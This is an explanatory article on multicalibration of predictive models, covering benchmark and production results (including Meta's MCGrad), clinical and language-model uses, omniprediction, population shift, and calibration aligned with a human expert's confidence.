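The argument holds only if the model is flexible enough to make the correction. Logistic regression adds up a separate effect for each feature, so it usually cannot raise the predictions for, say, young part-time workers without also changing those for other young people. This account fits a second set of tests by Hansen and colleagues, which used new groups, such as part-time workers in the income data and different loan types in the mortgage data. The table gives the worst-group smoothed error before any correction.

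| Base model | Income | Mortgages |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.116 | 0.168 |
| Neural network | 0.059 | 0.084 |
| Random forest | 0.035 | 0.053 |

The 2018 algorithm reduced the errors of logistic regression to 0.038 and 0.026. On the mortgage data, it also raised accuracy from 82.7% to 86.2%. A correction can thus improve both calibration and accuracy when the base model has missed a pattern that is visible in the groups.

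The theory does not guarantee that every large network will be multicalibrated. The proof assumes an idealised training process and concerns the loss on new cases, where a large network can make systematic errors even if it fits its training data almost perfectly. Hansen and colleagues also suggest that their image and text networks may not have captured the relevant groups well enough, which would explain why correction helped these networks more than the small tabular ones.

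### MCGrad's benchmark

Tax and colleagues compared MCGrad with other methods on 11 tabular datasets. Five came from Hansen and colleagues' study, and the rest were larger census tasks with up to 3.2 million cases. The base model was always logistic regression. They measured Meta's multicalibration error, the largest error in any group relative to its expected noise, on two collections of groups. One was a very large set generated automatically from the features, and the other was the short list of named groups that Hansen and colleagues used. The table gives the average reduction in error.

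| Method | Generated groups | Named groups |
|---|---|---|
| MCGrad | 56% | 54% |
| Single fit of shallow trees | 12% | 51% |
| Isotonic regression | 10% | 16% |
| 2018 algorithm | 1% | 36% |

MCGrad also lowered log loss by 10.4% on average, while isotonic regression and the 2018 algorithm barely changed it. Tax and colleagues argue that this contradicts the earlier findings that isotonic regression is often competitive and that multicalibration may reduce accuracy.

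The choice of groups explains much of MCGrad's lead. The 2018 algorithm and the single fit of shallow trees received only the named groups, so there was little reason to expect them to fix errors in thousands of other groups. On the named groups, the single fit did nearly as well as MCGrad.

Dataset size matters too. MCGrad reduced the error on the generated groups by 55% to 92% on the eight datasets with more than 100,000 cases, but by only about 3%, 4% and 16% on the three smaller ones. For the medical and credit data, the base model's error was only about four times the noise level to begin with, which is close to what chance alone can produce with many groups. Three of the five tabular datasets in the 2024 study were this small.

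The base model may matter most. MCGrad's trees can use every feature and combine them in ways that logistic regression cannot, so the improvement might come from adding a stronger model. Tax and colleagues did not test this by comparing MCGrad with boosted trees trained directly on the same data. Their appendix does include a version of MCGrad labelled "group features", which they do not define. The name and the results suggest that it received group memberships instead of the full set of features.

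| | Full MCGrad | "Group features" version |
|---|---|---|
| Average reduction in error, generated groups | 56% | 14% |
| Average reduction in log loss | 10.4% | 2.4% |
| Worst smoothed error in a named group, Californian income | 0.050 | 0.034 |

If this reading is right, about three quarters of both average gains depend on the additional features. The restricted version performs much like the single fit of shallow trees, which also uses only the groups. Yet the restricted version had a lower smoothed error than full MCGrad on the named groups in nine of the 11 datasets. The best method for improving the model as a whole may therefore not be the best for calibrating it on a few named groups.

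The 2024 study's results also suggest that a stronger base model could have provided some of the gain. On the Californian income data, an uncorrected random forest had an accuracy of 81.9% and a worst-group smoothed error of 0.046, compared with 77.9% and 0.063 for logistic regression.

The ranking of the methods also depends on how error is measured. On the same income data, the worst-group smoothed error reported in the appendix is 0.035 for the 2018 algorithm, 0.050 for MCGrad and 0.057 for isotonic regression. By this measure, MCGrad has a lower error than the 2018 algorithm on eight of the 11 datasets, though the difference is tiny on two of them.

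Both studies found a benefit when they tested the same kind of model on large datasets. In the main test by Hansen and colleagues, the 2018 algorithm reduced the worst-group error of logistic regression from 0.063 to 0.037 on the income data and from 0.101 to 0.040 on the mortgage data. With isotonic regression, the errors were 0.066 and 0.087. Hansen and colleagues' finding that good models gain little applies mainly to the more flexible models, which Tax and colleagues did not benchmark.

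### Results in production

Meta's production systems provide a harder test because many of the models there were already strong. On the Looper platform, Tax and colleagues ran live A/B tests on 27 models that used boosted trees followed by Platt scaling. Each test sent some traffic to the existing model and some to a version with MCGrad in place of Platt scaling. The MCGrad version did significantly better on the chosen metric for 24 of the 27 models, and the platform adopted it for those.

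A weak base model cannot explain these results, and better calibration does not fully explain them. For the four models with exact figures, MCGrad raised the area under the precision-recall curve by between 1.4% and 33.4%. This metric depends only on how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones. Platt scaling normally leaves the ranking unchanged, so any improvement comes from telling cases apart better. Squared error was available for three of the four models and fell by 0.5%, 1.6% and 7.2%. MCGrad's trees had evidently found patterns that the original models had missed. The trees may have had access to newer data or other features, and the comparison does not separate these effects from the effect of the method.

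On a second platform, Tax and colleagues evaluated models with and without MCGrad in two periods. In the first period, MCGrad improved log loss for 88.7% of 120 models and ECE for 86%. The table gives the change for the median model and for the model at the edge of the worst tenth, separately for each metric.

| | Log loss | Area under precision-recall curve | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| First period, median | −1.4% | +0.3% | −54% |
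| First period, worst tenth | +0.02% | −2.1% | +8% |
| Second period, median | −0.9% | +0.1% | −58% |
| Second period, worst tenth | +1.8% | −4.9% | +26% |

The typical model became much better calibrated but only slightly more accurate. The base models on this platform had no calibration step, so isotonic regression or Platt scaling might have achieved part of the improvement in ECE. In the worst tenth of models, MCGrad did some harm despite its check on validation data, especially in the second period, which covered 65 models. Tax and colleagues examined a sample of the failures and traced most of them to mistakes by engineers, such as training and test sets that came from clearly different populations.

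The published production figures show that MCGrad often improves a model overall, but none measures error within groups, so they don't show how well it protects minorities. The team that built the system also ran the evaluation. Adoption on live traffic is stronger evidence than a benchmark, but outside researchers cannot repeat the live tests.

### Language models and clinical risk scores

A confidence score for a language model's answer predicts whether the answer is correct, so an analyst can correct it like any other prediction of a yes-or-no outcome. The groups can be based on, for example, the topic or length of the question. According to Hansen and colleagues, Detommaso and colleagues used multicalibration in 2024 to improve such scores overall, without examining protected groups.

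Detommaso and colleagues found that the standard algorithm overfits easily. They adapted the bins to the data, ignored cells with too few cases and stopped the correction when squared error on a validation set no longer fell. Hansen and colleagues expected their search over tolerances to work about as well as early stopping. But they selected settings by calibration error rather than squared error, and the identical results in their tables suggest that the choice of measure matters.

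The correction's success also depends heavily on finding groups that separate reliable answers from unreliable ones. In Fedorova and colleagues' 2026 example of computer-security questions, a correction by topic missed the large difference between answers with and without several plausible alternatives. The language tests in the 2024 study do not address this problem. Their largest text model, DistilBERT, had fewer than 90 million parameters and classified comments as toxic or not, so the results are weak evidence about the confidence of current chatbots.

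In medicine, Barda and colleagues used multicalibration in 2020 for a model of the risk of death from COVID-19 that was built without individual-level data. In 2021, Barda and colleagues applied it to existing prediction models to improve their calibration in subpopulations. La Cava and colleagues later studied a variant for predicting hospital admissions. Hansen and colleagues note that such applied work used small models or only one or two datasets, and did not test the methods across a variety of datasets and models.

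Many clinical risk scores are regression formulas. In both large studies, multicalibration clearly helped logistic regression on datasets with more than 100,000 cases, but neither study found a clear benefit on the medical survey of 11,000 people. A single clinic may have even less data, and a group such as older patients with a particular condition may contain only a few dozen people. A health system that pools records from many hospitals is more likely to benefit, but it needs to test the correction at hospitals whose records were not in the pool.

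### A procedure for practitioners

Ordinary recalibration is fast and needs little or no tuning, so Hansen and colleagues recommend trying it before multicalibration. Their advice and the problems described above suggest the following steps.

1. Divide the labelled cases into sets for training, calibration, validation and testing. Keep related cases, such as images from the same patient, in the same set. If the model will serve new hospitals or regions, reserve some entire sites for testing.
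2. Measure the uncorrected model's smoothed calibration error in every group on the validation set. Use artificial outcomes drawn from its predictions to estimate how large the worst error would be by chance. If the real figure is no larger, the data give no reason to correct the model.
3. Fit Platt scaling and isotonic regression on the calibration set and measure the groups again. If the base model is linear, also train a random forest or boosted trees on the same features. Stop if one of these options brings the errors within the tolerance.
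4. If large errors remain in groups with enough cases, try multicalibration. Among the settings that bring the group errors within the tolerance, choose the one with the lowest log loss or squared error on the validation set. Keep the simpler options from step 3 in the comparison.
5. Use the test set once, to compare the chosen predictor with an uncorrected model trained on both the training and calibration sets. That model is the real alternative, because an analyst who does not correct her predictions has no need to hold back calibration data. Report log loss, accuracy, and the error and size of each group.
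6. Repeat the group measurements on newly labelled cases after deployment, and refit the correction if the errors have grown.

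## Using one set of predictions for many decisions and populations

The tests described so far measured predictors' calibration and accuracy. People who act on predictions also care about the losses from their decisions, and two people who use the same predictions may face different losses. They may also apply the predictions to a population unlike the one in the calibration set. Multicalibration offers guarantees for both situations, but each guarantee holds only under certain conditions.

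### What a user can rely on

As in the umbrella example, a user who sees only a calibrated prediction v does best to treat it as the true probability. If ℓ(a, y) is the loss from action a when the outcome is y, she should choose the action that minimises

v × ℓ(a, 1) + (1 − v) × ℓ(a, 0)

This rule, written k(v), depends on her losses and requires no data. If her loss is F for acting needlessly and M for missing a case, she should act whenever v is at least F ÷ (F + M).

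Hullman says this result can seem almost tautological, because it assumes a user who has only the prediction and judges her decisions by their average loss. It also offers little to a doctor who has to defend a particular decision, since calibration concerns averages over many patients. In a follow-up post, Hullman adds that equally calibrated predictors can differ in usefulness. If one forecaster knows everything about tomorrow's rain and nothing about the wind, and another knows only about the wind, a farmer would choose the first and a sailor the second.

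### One predictor for many losses

A model trained to minimize one loss function may not suit users with other loss functions. *Omnipredictors* (Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two features between 0.1 and 1, where the outcome has probability x₁ ÷ (x₁ + x₂). A user with a probability threshold of 50% should act when x₁ is at least x₂, and one with a threshold of 80% should act when x₁ is at least four times x₂. A linear model suited to the 50% threshold scores cases by x₁ − x₂. It ranks the case (1, 0.5) above (0.5, 0.1), although the first has a probability of 67% and the second 83%. Platt scaling and isotonic regression cannot correct this ranking because they never reverse the order of two cases.

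An omnipredictor avoids the problem. It is a predictor p that satisfies, for every loss ℓ in some family,

E[ℓ(k(p(x)), y)] ≤ min over c in C of E[ℓ(c(x), y)] + ε

The left side describes the user applying her own rule to the shared predictions, and the right side describes the best model in a class C, chosen for her loss. Gopalan and colleagues prove that a predictor multicalibrated for C is an omnipredictor for all convex losses that do not change too sharply with the action.

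The four equal blocks of people from the earlier example now have 250 people each, with true rates of 10% (neither A nor B), 30% (A only), 30% (B only) and 50% (both). Two clinics decide whom to scan. A missed case counts as a loss of 6 at either clinic, but a needless scan counts as a loss of 2 at the city clinic and 3 at the rural one, where patients travel further. Their thresholds for scanning are therefore 25% and 33.3%. The class C contains four policies: scan everyone, scan nobody, scan only members of A, and scan only members of B.

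| Policy | City clinic's loss | Rural clinic's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a constant prediction of 30% | 1,400 | 1,800 |
| Best policy in C for that clinic | 1,200 | 1,500 |
| Follow the multicalibrated predictions | 1,100 | 1,425 |
| Copy the other clinic's decisions under those predictions | 1,300 | 1,575 |

With the multicalibrated predictions, which here equal the true rates, the city clinic scans everyone in A or B, and the rural clinic scans only people in both A and B. Each clinic does better than it would with any policy in C. Giving both clinics the same list of patients to scan would have served one of them badly.

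### Why multicalibration is enough

Imagine replacing the real outcomes with outcomes drawn at random from the predicted probabilities. In this simulated population the predictions are the true probabilities, so no policy can beat the user's rule. The comparison carries over to real outcomes if both the user's policy and the rival model have the same average loss in the two populations:

real loss of her policy = simulated loss of her policy ≤ simulated loss of the rival = real loss of the rival

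*From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (2023) presents the proof in this form. Calibration gives the left equality because her action depends only on the prediction, and multiaccuracy gives the right one. For example, the loss from scanning members of A depends only on how many cases occur inside and outside A, and a multiaccurate predictor predicts both numbers correctly.

The constant prediction of 30% fails this last step. It implies that scanning only members of A would cost the city clinic 1,600, but the actual cost would be 1,200. The clinic therefore scans everyone, at a cost of 1,400.

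Full multicalibration also covers rivals that output a number, such as a dose. Among cases with the same prediction, it makes a rival's output uncorrelated with the outcome. If the loss is convex, replacing the rival's varying outputs with their average then barely increases the loss, and k(v) is at least as good as any other fixed output.

Squared error needs less than full multicalibration. For any rival c,

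E[(c − y)²] − E[(p − y)²] = E[(c − p)²] + 2E[(c − p)(p − y)]

The first term on the right is never negative. The last term is zero if p is multiaccurate for c and satisfies the earlier condition that uses the prediction as the weight. Gopalan, Kim and colleagues use this to show that those two conditions are enough to make p at least as good as the best model in the class.

### The comparison is only with the chosen class

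An omnipredictor can still be far from the best possible. In the earlier example of sex and age, a prediction of 30% for everyone is calibrated for women, men, older people and younger people. A rural clinic that followed it would scan nobody and lose 1,800 per 1,000 people. Scanning older women and younger men, whose true rate is 40%, would lose 1,500. The guarantee still holds, because no policy based on sex alone or age alone loses less than 1,800.

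Gopalan and colleagues show that the guarantee extends to weighted sums of a few models in the class, but not always to cut-offs applied to them. A predictor multicalibrated with blood pressure as a weight might do worse than the policy "treat everyone above 140". An analyst who expects to compare the predictor with such policies has to add the groups that their cut-offs define. The guarantee can also fail for losses that are not convex.

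Some users may need only a very small comparison class. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) shows that isotonic regression is an omnipredictor when compared only with order-preserving adjustments of the same base model. Under this guarantee, a user who would only make such adjustments gains nothing from multicalibration.

Multicalibration is also more than omniprediction requires. In *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction*, Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2026) prove that an omnipredictor need not get the overall average right. Suppose half of all outcomes are positive, and a pattern too complex for any model in the class to detect determines which ones. Predicting 50% for everyone is then about as good as anything in the class. Raising the prediction to 100% for just the positive cases moves some predictions towards the truth and none away from it, so no user does worse.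 But the average prediction is then 75%, while the outcome occurs in 50% of cases.

A user may also want to tell from the predictions how much better her policy is than a rival policy. Casacuberta and colleagues prove that this stronger guarantee does require multiaccuracy and a form of calibration, under mild assumptions about the losses.

Omniprediction is a weaker goal than multicalibration and can require less data. With every constant and logarithmic factor set to 1, omniprediction with an error of 0.05 takes about 400 cases, compared with 8,000 for multicalibration. *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (2025) proves that even overall calibration combined with multiaccuracy is harder than omniprediction. Casacuberta and colleagues note that this gap depends on using ECE to measure calibration.

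### Many losses and many groups

Omniprediction concerns the average loss over the whole population. In a hospital, an intensive-care doctor, a discharge planner and an actuary may each care about different patients as well as different losses. Balakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues (2025), in *Panprediction*, define a panpredictor as one that serves all such users. For every loss in the family and every group, the user's average loss within the group may exceed that of the best rival for that group by at most

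ε ÷ √(group's share of the population)

If ε is 0.02, the permitted excess is 0.1 for a group with a 4% share and 0.2 for one with a 1% share, on losses that range from −1 to 1. The guarantee is therefore weak for small minorities unless ε is very small.

Gopalan and colleagues derived a similar guarantee for convex losses from multicalibration. Balakrishnan and colleagues later covered a much wider range of losses using a weaker condition called step calibration. This condition requires that, for every threshold, the errors of all cases predicted at or below it nearly cancel within each group, and also among the group's members who get a low score from a rival. A user who acts above 25% treats predictions of 11% and 14% alike, so errors in opposite directions at those two levels do not affect her total loss. Step calibration needs less data because the analyst does not have to estimate the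 rate at every level separately.

For finite lists of groups and rival models, the number of cases needed grows with the logarithm of each list's length and, for randomized predictions, as 1/ε². For a fixed predictor, Balakrishnan and colleagues needed 1/ε³, which Noarov and Roth (2026) reduced to 1/ε² in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*. Their method restricts the random predictions for each kind of case to a range around its observed rate, with a narrower range for kinds that appear often in the sample. It then makes the random choices once, during training, so identical patients always receive the same prediction.

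These results are mathematical. Hullman noted in the follow-up post that experiments were scarce and that some medical statisticians considered the data requirements unrealistic. The large tests by Hansen and colleagues and by Tax and colleagues only partly address these concerns, because they do not compare one shared predictor with separate models trained for each user's loss function.

### Predictions for a changed population

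A hospital may want to use a predictor developed elsewhere. Suppose members of A make up half of the original population in the four-block example but 80% of the hospital's. The true average rate rises from 30% to 36%, so a constant prediction of 30% is now 6 points too low. A predictor that is multiaccurate for A and for everyone still gives the right average.

The reason is that an average over the new population is a weighted average over the old one:

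E_new[y − p(x)] = E_old[w(x) × (y − p(x))]

The weight w(x) is how common a kind of person is in the new population divided by how common they are in the old one. Here it is 1.6 for members of A and 0.4 for everyone else, which is the same as giving everyone a weight of 0.4 and adding 1.2 for members of A. The errors average zero over everyone and within A, so the weighted average of the errors is also zero.

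Kim, Kern and colleagues prove a general version of this in *Universal adaptability* (2022). The usual method, propensity score reweighting, estimates w from the features of both populations and uses it to reweight the old outcomes, so an analyst has to repeat the estimation for each new population. Kim and colleagues show that a single predictor does almost as well for every new population if its groups or weight functions include the possible ratios. The extra error is at most the predictor's tolerance plus a term for how poorly those ratios fit the real shift. They call the condition multicalibration, but their theorem needs only multiaccuracy, a point *HappyMap* (2023) repeats.

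They tested the approach on 15-year mortality in two US health surveys of about 20,000 adults each. Mortality was 27.7% in the survey used for training and 17.6% in the target survey. The table gives the error in estimated mortality, in percentage points.

| Target population | Old average | Reweighting | Random forest | Corrected forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10.10 | 2.37 | 1.11 | 0.52 |
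| Aged 18 to 24 | 1.57 | 0.00 | 6.03 | 1.76 |
| Aged 75 and over | 4.22 | 3.53 | 0.51 | 2.19 |
| Hispanic | 8.20 | 1.73 | 2.91 | 1.55 |

The uncorrected forest already removed most of the overall error, so the correction accounts only for the remaining improvement. It reduced the forest's error in 11 of the 12 demographic groups. But the error among people aged 18 to 24 was still 1.76 points, which is large relative to their true mortality of 2.2%.

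Another test estimated voter turnout under artificially exaggerated shifts. A correction based on ridge regression, a form of linear regression, kept the error low. A correction based on decision trees did well when the shift was generated by a tree, but had considerable error when it was generated by a logistic formula.

Ye and Li described the limits of the guarantee more fully in 2026. Their bound on the error grows with the distance between the real ratio w and the closest ratio that the correction can represent. Even when the two match perfectly, the guarantee is weak for small groups. If the new population is entirely made up of a group that was 5% of the old one, the tolerance is multiplied by 20, so a tolerance of 1 percentage point becomes 20 percentage points.

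The basic guarantee also covers only the average prediction in the new population. Ye and Li show that the predictor remains multicalibrated there if it is multicalibrated in the old population for every combination of a possible shift and a group. In their simulations with nonlinear shifts, corrections based on constants or linear functions helped little, while trees helped much more. They suggest trees when an analyst knows little about the likely shift, but trees can fail too, as they did in the turnout experiment. Testing several plausible shifts on the old data would be safer than relying on either type of correction.

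All of these results assume that people with the same features have the same risk in both populations. If a new treatment halves the death rate, a predictor fitted to older records will overestimate risk no matter how many groups the analyst included. She cannot detect this from the new patients' features alone, so she needs some of their outcomes. The two health surveys were a fairly easy case in this respect, because both covered US adults in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

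Hullman points out that organisations often keep a human expert involved partly to notice when a model's assumptions no longer hold. But an expert who can do this has information the model lacks, so the guarantee for a user who sees only the prediction does not apply to the expert.

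## Correcting predictions for what a person already believes

An expert who uses a model has two probabilities for each case, her own and the model's. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, studied when a sensible person can combine the two well. They found that multicalibration ensures this if the groups are levels of the person's confidence, but that calibration alone does not.

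### How a person combines two probabilities

In this account, the person first looks at the case, including details the model may not receive, such as how a patient speaks or moves. She then forms her human confidence, the probability she gives the outcome before seeing the model's prediction. After seeing the prediction, she decides whether to act. Acting is better if the outcome occurs, and not acting is better if it doesn't. Human confidence takes only a few ordered values, such as low, medium and high, because behavioural studies suggest people distinguish only a few levels.

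The main assumption is that, other things being equal, her decision never changes from yes to no if neither her probability nor the model's falls. For example, a doctor who treats a patient when she and the model both put the chance of benefit at 70% would also treat that patient if both put it at 80%. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call such a decision rule monotone. Many familiar rules are monotone, including acting when the model's probability is above some threshold, acting when the average of the two probabilities is, and acting only when both are high.

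They also call a person who decides this way rational, which is debatable, since a doctor who knew of an exception to the usual pattern would be right to break the rule. The assumption better describes someone who treats each probability as evidence in one direction and lacks the data to find exceptions.

### When calibrated advice falls short

Suppose a model predicts either 40% or 60%, and a doctor's confidence is either low or high. The four combinations are equally common. The table shows how often the outcome occurs in each.

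| Human confidence | Prediction of 40% | Prediction of 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 75% |
| High | 60% | 45% |

The model is perfectly calibrated, because the two rates in the first column average 40% and those in the second average 60%. The doctor's confidence is also slightly informative, since the outcome occurs in 47.5% of cases when the doctor's confidence is low and 52.5% when it is high. But when the model predicts 60%, the outcome is less likely if the doctor is confident.

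This could happen if the model relies on a blood test and the doctor on a symptom. Among patients with a negative test, the symptom might be a sign that the test missed the illness. Among those with a positive test, it might point to a different illness that also causes a positive result.

If the doctor only wants to be right as often as possible, she should act whenever the rate is above 50%. She would then be right in 80%, 60%, 75% and 55% of the cases in the four cells, or 67.5% overall. This rule is not monotone, because when the prediction is 60%, she acts if her confidence is low but not if it is high. Only six monotone rules are possible here.

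| Monotone rule | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| Never act | 50% |
| Always act | 50% |
| Act only if human confidence is high and the prediction is 60% | 47.5% |
| Act if human confidence is high | 52.5% |
| Act if the prediction is 60% | 60% |
| Act if human confidence is high or the prediction is 60% | 65% |

The best monotone rule is right 65% of the time. It makes the wrong choice only in the cell with a rate of 45%, because a monotone rule that acts in the cell with a rate of 75% must also act there.

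Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that there are infinitely many situations like this, in which the model is perfectly calibrated and the person's confidence is informative, but every monotone rule is worse than the best rule. The proof needs only two cells with the same prediction, where the rate is above the threshold for acting in the cell with lower human confidence and below it in the cell with higher confidence.

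Improving the model may not help. In the example, 40% and 60% could be the exact probabilities given the model's inputs for each patient. The problem would remain, because the doctor's confidence depends on information missing from those inputs.

The loss can also exceed 2.5 points. One construction in the proof has three levels of human confidence, three predictions and six equally common cells. If the outcome rate is 80% in three of the cells and 20% in the other three, the best rule is right 80% of the time and the best monotone rule is right only 70% of the time.

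The theorem shows that such cases exist, but not that they are common or do much harm. In a card game that Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez designed for *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025), deliberately creating this kind of conflict barely reduced the accuracy of the best monotone rule.

### Human-alignment and its error measures

The conflict disappears if the outcome never becomes less likely when the person's confidence and the model's confidence both stay the same or rise. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call this property human-alignment. Let r(h, b) be the rate of the outcome when human confidence is h and the model's prediction is b. Perfect alignment requires that

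r(h, b) ≤ r(h′, b′) whenever h ≤ h′ and b ≤ b′

The maximum alignment error is the largest violation of this condition:

max over h ≤ h′ and b ≤ b′ of ( r(h, b) − r(h′, b′) )

In the example it is 0.75 − 0.45 = 0.30. There is a smaller violation of 0.15 when the doctor's confidence is high, because the rate falls from 60% to 45% as the prediction rises. The expected alignment error is the average violation over all pairs of cells with h ≤ h′ and b ≤ b′, counting pairs that satisfy the condition as zero. The example has nine such pairs, including each cell paired with itself, so the expected alignment error is (0.30 + 0.15) ÷ 9 = 0.05.

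Chance inflates the maximum alignment error on small samples, as it does the worst-group calibration error. When Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez applied the measures to real data, they counted only cells with at least 30 cases. Even if two cells have 30 cases each and both have a true rate of 50%, the difference between their observed rates has a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points.

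The theoretical definition of alignment includes a tolerance α. An analyst may set aside up to a fraction α/2 of the cases at each level of human confidence, and no violation among the remaining cases may exceed α.

### What misalignment can cost

If alignment holds with tolerance α, some monotone rule is nearly as good as the best rule. As before, let F be the loss from acting needlessly and M the loss from missing a case. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that the best monotone rule loses at most

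α × (M + 1.5F)

more per case than the best rule. With perfect alignment, it loses nothing.

The proof uses a monotone rule with a cutoff for each level of human confidence. The cutoff is the lowest prediction at which the outcome rate reaches the threshold F ÷ (F + M), at that level or a lower one, and the rule is to act on predictions at or above it. This can mean acting in some cells where the rate is below the threshold, but alignment limits the shortfall to α. Acting when the rate is d below the threshold adds d × (F + M) to the average loss per case, so these mistakes add at most α × (F + M). The remaining 0.5αF allows for the cases that were set aside.

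The bound can be very loose. In the four-cell example, F and M are both 1 and α is 0.30, so the bound allows a loss of 75 percentage points of accuracy. The actual loss is 2.5 points, because the best monotone rule errs in a quarter of the cases, and the rate there is only 5 points below the threshold. The bound is more informative when α is small. In the earlier rural clinic example, where F is 3 and M is 6, a tolerance of 0.01 limits the extra loss to 105 per 1,000 patients, compared with a total loss of 1,425 under the best decisions.

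### Finding the right monotone rule

Alignment ensures that a good monotone rule exists, but the person still has to find it. Suppose a doctor and a model are both calibrated, and the three cells below are equally common.

| Doctor's probability | Model's probability | True rate |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 100% |
| 70% | 40% | 40% |
| 40% | 70% | 40% |

Alignment is perfect here. Either party deciding alone, and acting whenever its probability was above 50%, would be right 66.7% of the time. Averaging the two probabilities gives 55% in the last two cells, so a doctor who averaged them would act in every cell and be right only 60% of the time. She would also be right 60% of the time if she followed whichever party was further from 50%. The best rule is to act only when both probabilities are 70%, which is right 73.3% of the time, but she could not identify this rule from the two probabilities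 alone.

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that no general formula avoids this problem. If a fixed rule, monotone or not, turns the parties' calibrated probabilities into yes-or-no decisions and is never less accurate than the least accurate party, it must essentially always follow the same party. It can depart from that party only when another party predicts exactly 0% or 100%. A prediction of 95% isn't enough, because it may no longer be calibrated once the other party's prediction is known.

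Without further assumptions, such as independence between the parties' predictions, a better rule requires data on how often the outcome occurs for each combination of their predictions. A person could gather this data through experience, and alignment makes that easier. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) shows that under perfect alignment, the best rule has one threshold for each level of human confidence, and the person acts when the model's prediction is above it. With four confidence levels and 100 possible model predictions, she has to learn four thresholds instead of 400 separate decisions.

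The loss from learning is the total utility the decision-maker loses over T decisions, compared with always using the best rule. Ignoring constants, this loss can be as large as √(levels × predictions × T) in general. With perfect alignment, a simple learning method keeps it to √(levels × T × log T), however many different predictions the model makes. The result assumes that she learns the outcome whatever she decides. This assumption fails for a bank, which never finds out whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid.

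### Why multicalibration gives alignment

If an analyst already has data on both parties, she can correct the model so that the person doesn't have to do this learning. She treats each level of human confidence as a group and corrects the model until it is multicalibrated over these groups. In the four-cell example, she replaces each prediction with the rate in its cell.

| Human confidence | Original prediction of 40% | Original prediction of 60% |
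|---|---|---|
| Low | Show 20% | Show 75% |
| High | Show 60% | Show 45% |

The doctor can now act whenever the displayed probability is above 50%, and this rule is right 67.5% of the time. The rule is monotone because it depends only on the displayed probability and acts at every value above the threshold. The maximum alignment error falls from 0.30 to 0.

The general proof is short. Suppose the rate in every cell is within α/2 of the displayed prediction. If h ≤ h′ and b ≤ b′, then

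r(h, b) ≤ b + α/2 ≤ b′ + α/2 ≤ r(h′, b′) + α

so no violation exceeds α. The first and last steps use multicalibration, and the middle one uses b ≤ b′. The definition of multicalibration with tolerance α/2 also allows the analyst to set aside a fraction α/2 of each level, which is exactly what the definition of alignment permits.

The proof never uses h ≤ h′, so the result holds even if the person's confidence is uninformative or tends to be higher when the outcome is less likely. Every case belongs to some level, so the corrected predictions are also calibrated overall.

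Predictions can be aligned without being multicalibrated. If we swap the 75% and 45% in the original example, the rates at a prediction of 60% become 45% for low confidence and 75% for high confidence. The original predictions of 40% and 60% are then perfectly aligned, although every cell is off by 15 or 20 points. The doctor would then do best to follow her own confidence and ignore the model. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez suggest that a method designed only for alignment might need less data than multicalibration, but it might not give the person probabilities she can compare directly with her threshold.

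### Binning within levels of human confidence

Each case has only one level of human confidence, so these groups do not overlap. Correcting the predictions at one level doesn't change those at another, so the analyst doesn't need the repeated shifts of the 2018 algorithm. She can proceed as follows.

1. For each case in the calibration set, ask the person for a probability before showing her the model's prediction. Record both probabilities and the eventual outcome.
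2. Sort the human probabilities into a few levels.
3. Within each level, sort the cases by the model's prediction and divide them into bins of equal size. If many predictions are identical, add a tiny amount of random noise to break ties.
4. Compute the observed rate of the outcome in each bin.
5. For a new case, ask for the person's probability first, find the level and bin, and show the observed rate instead of the model's original prediction.

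Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez used this procedure in their card game, where players guessed whether a card drawn from a partly hidden pile was red. They divided human confidence into four equal ranges, with five bins in each, and recruited 302 people to provide calibration data. After exclusions, about 6,200 rounds remained, an average of about 310 for each of the 20 cells. The maximum alignment error fell from 0.20 to 0.12 and the expected alignment error from 0.0069 to 0.0024. Unlike a hospital, they knew the true probabilities, because they knew how many red cards were in each pile. They could therefore average these probabilities instead of the outcomes, which removed much of the noise.

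The bins can reverse the order of the model's predictions, which is sometimes necessary. In the four-cell example, the doctor with high confidence sees 60% when the original prediction was 40%, and 45% when it was 60%. Isotonic regression within each level cannot reverse the order, so it would show 52.5% in both cells, and the doctor would again be right only 65% of the time.

If the analyst also wants calibration by age or sex, the groups overlap and she can no longer bin each one separately. She can instead run the 2018 algorithm on the whole collection. With tolerance α′ and prediction levels of width λ, its output satisfies alignment with tolerance 2α′ + λ. For example, α′ = 0.0375 and λ = 0.025 give an alignment tolerance of 0.1.

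### How much data the binning needs

Suppose there are H levels of human confidence with N bins each, and the analyst accepts a probability ξ that the guarantee fails. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez show that the number of cases needed in each level is at most

N × (2 log(2HN/ξ) ÷ α² + 2)

Every displayed probability is then within α/2 of the true rate in its cell, and alignment holds with tolerance α. The table applies the formula to four levels and five bins, with a 5% chance of failure.

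| α | Largest error in any cell | Cases per level | Cases in four levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 10 points | 1,700 | 6,700 |
| 0.10 | 5 points | 6,700 | 27,000 |
| 0.05 | 2.5 points | 27,000 | 107,000 |

The total must be higher if the analyst can't choose how many cases fall into each level. For α = 0.10 and four equally common levels, about 31,000 randomly collected cases would almost certainly be enough. The general formula in the proof gives about 870,000, because it uses a much more cautious method to ensure that every level has enough cases.

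An analyst may need fewer cases in practice than even the table requires, because that requirement guarantees the accuracy of all 20 cells at once. With 100 cases in a cell, the observed rate has a standard deviation of at most 5 percentage points, so 2,000 cases spread evenly over the cells would give a rough correction. But rough corrections can lead to wrong decisions near the threshold. If the cell with a true rate of 45% had only 50 calibration cases, its observed rate would exceed 50% about one time in five, and the doctor would then be told to act on cases in that cell when she should hold back.

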